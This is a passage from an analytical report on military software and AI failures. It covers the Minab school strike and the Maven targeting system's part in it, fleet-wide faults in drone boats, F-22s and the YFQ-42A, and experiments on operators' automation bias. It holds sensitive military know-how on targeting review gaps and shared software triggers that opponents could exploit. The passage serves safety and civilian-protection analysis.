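Nobody has published the documents that Claude summarised, and they may not have included the school's file. If they did, an accurate summary would have repeated the file's false label. It might also have left out the dates of the underlying reports, and those dates could have made a careful reader suspicious.

Maven's clearest effect was on speed. Bloomberg reported that it cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. O'Connor writes that 13,000 targets had been struck by the end of the first month.

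### How people approved the target

People had several chances to notice the school. The base at Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one the military selects in advance. Former military leaders told Semafor that it probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images.

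These checks overlapped more than they appear to. The legal review depended on the record, so a lawyer who read that a building was a naval facility would probably conclude that attacking it was lawful. The image comparison was the best tool for finding an unnoticed change and could have revealed the new wall and entrance, but staff would normally ask for it only after noticing an anomaly.

Another step, target vetting, is optional and checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

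Semafor's sources thought that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But sources in Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said that critical databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. They said senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

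Both accounts can be true if the warnings reached commanders but not the reviewers below them. If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that some of the data were old and accepted the risk, perhaps without knowing which buildings it affected. In that case, people trusting a screen that gave no sign of trouble would not fully explain the approval.

Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, after cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. The Pentagon also keeps a "no-strike list" of hospitals, schools and other protected places, but Wes Bryant, a former official at its civilian-protection centre, told AP that the list was well known there to be out of date. If the school was missing from it, two supposedly separate safeguards failed because neither record had kept up with changes on the ground.

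### Was the software to blame?

In March, Semafor's sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They also said AI would have been unlikely to make the same error because it can take in far more information. Semafor added that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on its lists.

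By September, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for Maven. They said that it had recommended the school and that some Central Command personnel had trusted its recommendations too much. According to Erfan's summary, some had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

The accounts agree that people left the record uncorrected, but they disagree on whether Maven had any part in what followed. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, because they took part in the review and spoke six months later, after investigators had interviewed the service members involved. But they may have had reasons to share the blame with a contractor. Some of Semafor's sources had no direct role in the strike and were describing how such targets usually reach the list.

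Semafor's claim that AI would probably have avoided the error may be true of a system set up to look for schools. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and a simple web search might have found it too. But Maven evidently didn't run such a check, or nobody acted on the result. AI's ability to read a great deal of information doesn't prevent such errors if its task is to propose targets from existing records.

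The original error was a false label that predates the war by years, and the software did not cause it. The New York Times' sources said that Central Command officers created the strike coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Nobody has reported that a model invented the target or changed its label.

Maven probably passed the error on. A recommendation goes beyond the record it draws on by presenting a site as worth attacking now. Staff who saw the school on the list of recommendations may have assumed that the system had weighed the evidence, when it may only have used the site's label. Opinio Juris noted in July that public debate had centred on whether an AI system had mistaken a school for a military target. That question does not cover errors passed on in this way, while all the software works as designed.

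It is harder to tell whether Maven also removed the time for checking. The Carnegie Endowment's Steven Feldstein told Newsweek that operators had very little time to review the intelligence. But if Maven cut the work of listing targets from hours to minutes, commanders could have used the saved time for verification. They used it to attack more targets instead. The school had also been recognisable from above since at least 2018, so analysts had years before the last days of February to correct the record.

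The United States might have hit the school even without Maven. Crootof (2026) discusses Minab alongside the Kabul strike of 2021 and a 2015 American strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people. In a slower campaign, the United States might still have attacked the same naval base on the first day, using the same record. Or it might have had fewer targets and reached Minab later, after the school had sent everyone home. At 10:15 that morning, Iranian state media announced that schools across the country would close.

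The most important software-related fault may have been a misunderstanding about who was checking the data. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to catch old intelligence, while Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are accurate, Maven weakened a human check without replacing it. This differs from ordinary automation bias because staff were relying on the software for a task that Palantir says was never part of its function.

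### What the inquiries have established

CNN's sources said that Pentagon staff completed two stages of a "battle damage assessment" within a week, and that these indicated American responsibility. One source said that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened, because the information was obviously old. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the military had begun a formal investigation by 12 March. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a first version of the findings in April.

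CNN's sources said Central Command then restricted access to the interviews with service members to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. By early July, no one had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts typically examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the delay was due to failures going back years. One of CNN's sources replied that the investigation and the third stage could have happened at the same time.

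The official explanation is plausible for a report that assigns blame, because such a report should be thorough. It does not explain why other planners could not have been given a short warning in March about stale records. Those planners still had no explanation for the error, even though some of their colleagues already knew the likely cause. Something similar happened before Dhahran, when the office that understood the Patriot's clock error failed to tell crews how long they could safely run the system.

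Pressure on the Pentagon to publish its findings has had little effect. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported one such demand in July. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by the 26th, while Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased. By contrast, after the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

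| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Partly official |
| The school's record was out of date | Leaks to several news organisations |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Leaks to CNN |
| Maven recommended the school and some staff trusted it too much | Leaks to Bloomberg |
| What Maven displayed, what Claude summarised and who approved the target | Unpublished |

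The first row is marked "partly" because the clearest public statement is cautious. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump first blamed Iran. He later said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

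The UN mission published its own findings in September. According to CP24's *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In the mission's view, the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026).

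The mission's finding of recklessness fits the leaked accounts, in which planners chose the building deliberately but did not verify what it was, and so may not have known it was a school. The mission called the school clearly identifiable, and the 2018 image supports this. According to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), however, the mission had no access to Iran and based its whole report, which covers much besides Minab, on interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, video and documents. Washington did not answer the mission's three letters. The mission's findings are not binding, and they cannot show what Maven displayed to the people who approved the strike.

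### Checks that could have stopped the strike

The most direct remedy for an outdated record is an expiry date, after which the software would stop offering the site as a target until someone confirmed what it was. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, a two-year limit would reduce wrong records from 20 to at most four, if the confirmations were reliable. The drawback is that some real military sites would drop off the list just when a war began, and forces might suffer attacks from a base they could have destroyed.

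If CNN's sources are right, the databases already contained warnings about old intelligence, and commanders bypassed them. An expiry date would therefore have to block the target unless a named officer gave a written reason for an exception. Even then, a hurried reviewer could renew the date without checking properly, and the school's record had passed several reviews.

Linking the databases would have shown the 2019 note to anyone who opened the record. This is probably the easiest remedy for Minab itself, because an analyst had already done the work. But links can spread errors as well as corrections, so when two databases conflict, the target should be suspended until a person has resolved the conflict.

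Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times automatically comparing targets with public maps. This would add evidence from outside the military's own records and would be quick to do for thousands of sites. Iran could exploit the check by labelling bases as schools, so a target marked as a school should get a closer look rather than be removed automatically.

Fresh imagery would help most if the military compared it with older images of every site, without waiting for a reviewer to notice an anomaly. The comparison would have flagged the fence and the entrance at Minab. It would miss changes inside a building, such as an office becoming a clinic, and it would flag many harmless changes that somebody would have to examine.

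After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The feature shows that such a check was feasible, but not that its absence caused the strike. Its value will depend on which sources it checks. A ten-year-old record can still be consistent, so a check of the target database alone might have found nothing wrong with the school's record.

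Independent human review also needs outside evidence, as well as enough people. One civilian-harm specialist reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. But most fixed targets are listed long before a war, so their review can begin earlier. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, enough for a web search and a look at a recent image, would take 167 hours, which 21 analysts could complete in one eight-hour day. Reviewers should check what is at the coordinates now before they see the label in the record.

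Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He also urged militaries to assess the results after using AI, because otherwise they cannot tell whether it is making things better or worse.

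Once officials knew that outdated information had probably caused the Minab strike, Central Command could have acted before the full inquiry finished by suspending every fixed target whose record nobody had confirmed recently and reinstating each one after a fresh check. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Any other school or clinic wrongly recorded on that list may have been struck too, and the Pentagon has not said whether anyone has checked for such errors.

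## Drone boats and aircraft that share the same software

The false record at Minab could mislead many planners because they all relied on the same database. Similarly, every vehicle in a fleet of uncrewed boats or aircraft may run the same program, so one fault can disable all of them on the same day. The fault may come from an update, or from a wrong command or setting sent to every vehicle. It may also be present in every copy for years before the vehicles all meet the condition that triggers it.

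A shared fault may leave average losses unchanged but make mission failure much more likely. Suppose a mission needs seven of ten boats, and each boat has a 5% chance of breaking down. If the breakdowns are independent, fewer than seven boats will be working about once in 1,000 missions. If a shared fault causes all the breakdowns, all ten boats will fail together about once in 20 missions. Both cases average half a breakdown per mission, so a maintenance report that gave only the average would not show the difference.

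### F-22s over the Pacific in 2007

In February 2007 a group of F-22s, then the US Air Force's newest fighters, left Hawaii for Okinawa on their first overseas deployment. Several hours into the flight, their navigation and communications systems failed, according to Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007). The pilots tried restarting the systems without success, and tanker aircraft escorted the jets back to Hawaii. In a CNN interview transcribed by Defense Industry Daily, Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, said the fuel systems had also failed.

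Accounts differ on how many jets turned back. FlightGlobal reported 12, while Burnett and Cobbs (2007) reported half a dozen in the Orlando Sentinel. The Air Force's *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007) reported that ten reached Okinawa about a week later.

Shepperd said the systems failed at the International Date Line. The Air Force confirmed a software problem in the navigation system, but would not discuss the date line when FlightGlobal asked about it. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggested that the trigger was the change in longitude at the line, not the change of date. Longitude rises to 180 degrees west and then continues from 180 degrees east. If a program stores west as negative, a jet flying west across the line goes from −179.9 to +179.9. Simple subtraction gives a movement of 359.8 degrees, almost all the way round the world, when the jet has moved 0.2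 degrees. A correct program allows for the jump:

change in longitude = ((new − old + 180) mod 360) − 180

Here "mod 360" means the remainder after dividing by 360, and the result is −0.2, or 0.2 degrees west. The F-22's actual error may have been different, but Shepperd said it was in a couple of lines of code. If longitude was the trigger, that would also explain why restarting did not help, since the aircraft was still on the far side of the line afterward. A restart at Dhahran, by contrast, would have set the Patriot's clock back to zero.

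Lockheed Martin, the jet's main contractor, developed a software patch within 48 hours, according to Time. The general commanding the air force in the region called the failure "a minor issue". Thomas Christie, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that it could have been disastrous in combat or bad weather. He added that thoroughly testing software as complex as the F-22's was almost impossible. That is true in general, but testing could probably have caught this failure, because the date line lay on the route of the first deployment and engineers on the ground can usually feed simulated positions to a navigation computer.

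The Air Force could also have sent one jet and a tanker across first. That would have delayed the others slightly but exposed only one jet to the fault. The tankers could lead the F-22s home because the fault had not affected the tankers' navigation. Uncrewed jets that had lost navigation and communications might have had no way to follow them.

### Thirty boats that stopped together

American drone boats are now in operational use. On 4 December 2026 one rescued an F-16 pilot who had ejected off Oman, as Gordon (2026) reports in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*. The Navy was still testing such boats in 2025, and three exercises went wrong between May and July of that year.

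In May, the Navy was launching 30 boats that ran Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The crews evidently could not get them moving again and spent the night towing them ashore, finishing at 9 a.m.

Idling is sensible for a single boat that receives an input it cannot use, but 30 boats idling at once became a hazard to the other vessels in the exercise. Designers therefore need to test a fail-safe on the whole group as well as on one vehicle. A second, simpler control channel might have let the crews steer the boats home remotely, though it would have given an opponent another signal to jam or imitate.

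In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. They also complained that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky summarises the company's reply to this and other critical coverage. Anduril said that a software fault had forced crews to tow several uncrewed vessels to shore, and that engineers had fixed it before testing resumed. It argued that large exercises are the right place to find such problems because they join systems built on different assumptions. This is a fair defence of testing, but it does not answer the sailors' complaint about the company's advice. Anduril's reply also did not identify the fault, so other users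 could not tell from it whether their own boats were at risk.

### A towing accident and a collision

Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces an account of a towing incident from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. On 23 June, support vessels were towing 16-foot drone boats called GARCs, made by BlackSea Technologies, out of a harbour in southern California. The drones' engines were in neutral. One drone, which ran software from L3Harris, suddenly switched into autonomous mode. In that mode it was instructed to stay 80 metres from all other objects, so it sped off, still tied to the towboat.

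The towboat's captain could not take control of the drone. It swerved from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw the captain into the water, then turned and advanced at speed. Another captain steered between them, and a third boat rescued the first captain. All this took three minutes.

A Navy spokesperson soon told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command. According to Manson, investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message disabling the lock that kept the drone out of autonomous mode. L3Harris replied that the operator was not its employee and that its software had proven able to control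 many kinds of vehicles.

The drone started moving because of the mistaken command, and it may have pulled away from the towboat because of the 80-metre rule. But Manson writes that it remains unclear why the drone then turned back towards the towboat. The same turn could happen again after any other accidental start.

After the accident, the programme added a physical button to each drone to block accidental commands, and made the drones display their current mode prominently. The button is a good remedy because it prevents one wrong message from activating a whole fleet, but somebody has to visit each boat before a mission, which takes time when there are hundreds. A towboat captain would still benefit from a way to cut the drone's engine, since the button might fail or someone might press it too early.

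In July, during another test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters reporter David Jeans. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact.

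A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software for some of the vessels, but did not say whether the accidents were the reason.

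The explanation of the collision is much less complete than that of the towing accident, and does not establish whether the second boat failed to detect the first or detected it and failed to turn. A detection failure would call for better sensors or shared position reports, and a failure to turn would call for different steering software. A temporary rule requiring every moving boat near a stalled one to slow down and keep clear until an operator had located the stalled boat could have covered both cases. Stopping every boat in the exercise would have been simpler, but could have recreated the hazard of May.

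### The crash of an uncrewed combat aircraft

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's new Collaborative Combat Aircraft, crashed shortly after taking off from an airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. Its maker, General Atomics, paused flight tests the same day, before it knew the cause (*Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026).

General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a joint review with the Air Force found the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses these values to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. If it places the centre of gravity too far forward, for example, it may raise the nose too sharply. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president told Aviation Week that the fault came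 from a newly designed autopilot.

The YFQ-42A crash was not caused by an error by the "AI pilot". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot handles basic flying. Separate mission software, from other companies, chooses manoeuvres based on a human operator's directions.

General Atomics changed the autopilot software and resumed flights on 20 May, 44 days after the crash. Meanwhile, the Air Force was flying a rival aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, credited a "resilient, multi-vendor approach" with keeping the programme on schedule, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). Helfrich also said the Air Force would rather accept risk in testing than in operations. The crash supports this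 policy, since the same fault could have brought down several aircraft in a war.

The Air Force has since ordered both types, as Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. Having two designs protects the fleet from a fault in either autopilot, but not from a fault in mission software that both aircraft use. General Atomics advertises how quickly its aircraft can take on new mission software, but the easier it is to move a program between aircraft, the more aircraft may share that program's faults.

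### Failing together or one after another

The F-22s probably failed together because each jet ran the same code under the same condition, so cutting the radio links between them would have made no difference. Other failures spread from vehicle to vehicle. Suppose one drone boat misidentifies a fishing boat as an enemy vessel and sends this track to ten others. Even though their own software may not have the fault, they will act on the false track if they accept it as correct. Cutting the link would protect them, but replacing their software with another company's might not.

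The July collision was a third kind of failure, because the stalled boat endangered the other one just by being in its way.

Operators may struggle at first to tell whether a fault is spreading between vehicles. A faulty update that reaches five vehicles an hour will look like a spreading error even if the vehicles never exchange data. To check, operators can disconnect a few vehicles that still work and keep them running the same software version in the same conditions. If the disconnected vehicles fail too, the cause is probably in their own software. If only the connected vehicles fail, the most likely cause is shared data.

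Engineers can look for such routes before an accident. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, propose drawing a diagram of every point where people and machines exchange information. Analysts then list how each exchange could fail and trace the causes and consequences. A system's design can amplify or dampen a failure as it passes along. For example, a warning light with a single threshold can flicker, as Maven's boxes did in Somalia. A second system that reacts to every flicker will amplify the problem, but one that waits for a larger change will stay steady. Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic control system, so its value for finding real faults is unproven.

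The simplest protection against a false shared track is to label every shared track with the sensor that produced it and the time. When eleven boats hold the same track, their software can then count it as one observation instead of eleven. A boat should also have an observation from a second source before it fires, though this will be hard to get when only one boat is close enough to see the attacker.

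### Staged updates, older versions and mixed fleets

A staged release puts an update on a few vehicles first, so that a new fault harms only those. Suppose an update causes a crash on one flight in 100, and the Air Force installs it on five aircraft that each fly twice a day. After a week, or 70 flights, the chance that the fault has caused a crash is only 50%. It takes about a month for that chance to reach 95%.

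The first group should fly in the places and conditions where the fleet is going, because even a month of flights over California would not reveal a fault like the F-22's. Delaying an update can also be dangerous when it repairs a serious fault. The correction for the Patriot's clock reached Dhahran a day late, and a cautious release would have taken even longer. A warning and a temporary workaround can go to everyone immediately while engineers test the update on a few vehicles.

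Returning to an earlier version is often the fastest fix when a problem starts just after an update, because nobody has to find the cause first. It does not help if the earlier version has the same fault. That version may also have security holes that the update closed, or be unable to read new maps and messages. To restore it reliably, a unit needs a record of everything that affects each vehicle's behaviour, including settings, map data and the parameters of any trained model. The sailors' warning in May concerned a configuration, so reinstalling the program with the same wrong settings would not have fixed the problem.

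Using different software across a fleet makes total failure rarer but partial failure more common. Suppose each of two programs has a 5% chance of a disabling fault in a given month. If all 40 aircraft run one program, there is a 5% chance of losing the use of all of them. If 20 run each program and the faults are independent, the chance of losing the use of all 40 falls to 0.25%, but the chance of losing the use of at least 20 rises to 9.75%. The 0.25% figure is optimistic, because two companies working from the same specification can make the same mistake. The military must also pay for two development teams, two sets of tests and more training.

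Bellotti describes how Google deliberately triggers errors in its own internal services to check whether people and systems can cope when a trusted component fails. Google does this because many of its worst outages happened when design teams had assumed that those services would never fail. A navy could switch off navigation on a few boats during an exercise. This might damage some of them, but it would show whether the other boats avoid them and whether the crew can bring them home.

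### What a data recorder should keep

A recorder on a drone boat or aircraft works like an airliner's, but it must also capture what the software was doing. It should save the inputs and software version, which any investigation needs, as well as the current mode and every command with its sender and time. With this record, investigators of the towing accident could trace the mistaken command to the dock and might learn why the boat turned back.

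A log of commands and modes that saves 1 kilobyte ten times a second produces 36 megabytes an hour, while compressed video at 5 megabits a second produces about 2.25 gigabytes. A small vehicle could therefore keep the full log and only the last several minutes of video from each camera. If the vehicle sinks behind enemy lines, an opponent may recover the recorder and learn how the software behaves. Encryption reduces this risk. Sending the log home by radio avoids losing it but can reveal the vehicle's position.

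### When to ground every copy

Commanders should decide before a war how many unexplained failures will ground a fleet, because the pressure to keep flying is greatest once fighting has begun. The US Army National Guard grounded its pilots in 2024 after two crashes in two weeks (Winkie, 2024, *National Guard orders aviation safety pause after Apache crashes*). General Atomics stopped after one crash, a precaution that was easy to take during testing.

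For combat, Bellotti recommends an error budget, meaning the number of errors that can occur in a given period before they endanger the mission. The budget should account for ordinary accidents. Suppose a fleet of 40 uncrewed aircraft makes 80 flights a day, and mechanical failures normally destroy one aircraft per 1,000 flights. The fleet would then lose two or more aircraft by chance on about 0.3% of days. Two unexplained losses in a day would therefore be good evidence of a new fault, and an alarm triggered by two losses would go off needlessly about once a year.

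Suppose two of these uncrewed aircraft, which protect piloted jets, crash in one day for no known reason. The jets make 40 flights a day, and 0.5% of those flights end in a loss with the uncrewed aircraft, compared with 1.5% without them. All these numbers are invented.

If the fleet keeps flying and the fault continues at the same rate, it will destroy about two uncrewed aircraft a day. Grounding the fleet will prevent this, but cost an extra 0.4 piloted jets a day (1% of 40). A third choice is to keep the uncrewed aircraft on simpler tasks, which might cause a quarter of the crashes and give half the protection. The best choice depends on how many uncrewed aircraft the commander would give up to save one jet and its pilot:

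| Choice | Uncrewed aircraft lost per day | Extra jets lost per day | Daily cost if a jet and pilot count as 2 uncrewed aircraft | As 5 | As 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep flying | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Simpler tasks only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Ground the fleet | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |

Most commanders would probably value a pilot's life more than ten uncrewed aircraft, so in this example they should keep the fleet flying. But two crashes in 80 flights are weak evidence of the fault's true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 9%. At 9%, the fleet would lose about seven aircraft on the first day and would soon be too small to protect anyone.

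The answer also changes if the fault sometimes makes the uncrewed aircraft shoot at friendly piloted jets rather than crash. If this destroys a jet on more than one in 200 uncrewed flights, the fleet will kill more pilots than it saves, and the commander should ground the fleet or at least disarm it.

Repair time also matters, because a fault keeps repeating until someone fixes it or stops using the system. If the repair took 44 days, as it did for the YFQ-42A, a fleet of 40 aircraft that kept flying twice a day would lose about 36 of them. Grounding the fleet for that long would lead to the loss of nearly 18 extra jets. In that case, the commander would do better to try an earlier software version on a few aircraft within the first days, and return the rest to full duty if those fly safely.

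If the fault has a single trigger, as the F-22's probably did, the fleet could also lose every aircraft in the air within minutes. An opponent who discovers the trigger may cause it on purpose. Until the cause is known, a commander who keeps flying the aircraft should send them out in small groups on different routes and hold some in reserve, even though each group will protect the jets less.

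## Experiments on whether operators catch a machine's mistake

A commander can ground a faulty fleet only after someone notices the fault. When an AI teammate identifies objects or recommends targets, the operator often has the best chance to notice an error because they see each output before anyone acts on it. Researchers have tested how well people notice such errors by giving them a task and advice, some of it wrong, and recording what they do.

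Operators can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong outputs, as Patriot crews did in 2003. Algorithm aversion leads them to reject an automated system's advice in favour of their own judgement, even when the advice is more reliable. Making operators more suspicious may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, so a good experiment has to include both correct and incorrect advice.

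### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten further rounds.

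After most answers, participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions said this adviser had either had "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer. In the remaining rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

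People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Random advice on a choice between two options contradicts the first answer half the time, so if people changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in about 46% of disagreements. They changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested than when it was still in training. The human analyst was more persuasive than the AI when both were well tested, but less persuasive when both were still in training.

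Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. When the advice came from an AI, people with the lowest scores changed about 20% of their answers, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The 16% figure is uncertain because very few people scored that high. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the factual questions about AI correctly.

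The curve shows how readily people took the AI's advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad, because a changed answer could be either a correction or a mistake. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background corrected an error, and the rest introduced one. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70% of changes were corrections.

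Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do this task differently from anyone else. The practice rounds cast doubt on that argument, because participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is almost guessing loses little by following an adviser described as well tested, whereas a trained gunner has knowledge to weigh against the advice. The experiment can therefore show what makes advice persuasive, but it does not reliably show how often a trained crew would accept a wrong identification.

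### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested AI adviser as for one still in training, while the comparison group made almost no distinction between the two.

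Military education may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the public's 52%, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

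Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, about the same share as the public, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 44% is probably too high. It is based on 516 trials, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The advice would have been correct in about half of the 516, or 258, and they count 229 of those as rejections. But cadets who identified most aircraft correctly must often have had the right answer already, and so had nothing to change.

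*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment in Australia in which 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching and was allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those of an object-recognition program, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore every label.

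This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the trainees apparently gave little weight to correct labels, which could have prevented many mistaken shootings. In the clearer version of one set of films, the study's statistical model implies that trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he held a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

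The largest of these military studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The experiment measured which strikes people approved, not whether they could spot a wrong target.

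These findings seem to conflict with reports that some American personnel trusted Maven too much before the Minab strike. Both may be accurate, because experiments leave out much of what produces trust at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A session of ten or twelve decisions cannot reproduce months of good results or pressure from a commander who wants more targets by the evening. Kahn and colleagues also note that standing procedures can call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, and an operator who follows such a procedure may have no personal bias.

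### What explanations can and cannot do

One proposed remedy is for the system to give reasons for its outputs, so that operators can reject those with bad reasons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a four-year programme on explainable AI from 2017. *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) gives its goal as enabling users to understand, trust and manage AI systems. According to Gunning's 2017 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a user should be able to find out why a system did something, when it fails and how to correct an error.

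One of DARPA's teams found that there may be no good reason for what a system does. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained a program to play Amidar, a video game in which the player collects points while avoiding enemies. The program appeared to play cleverly, sometimes moving towards an enemy and turning into a side path at the last moment. The team wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", which imply that the program would have acted differently if the enemy had not been there.

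When Druce and colleagues checked such claims by changing the game, the program's reactions made no sense. Its score collapsed even when they removed enemies, which should have made the game easier. The program had memorised good moves for situations that came up often and had no general rule about enemies. They compare it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and cannot say what the character would do in a different scene.

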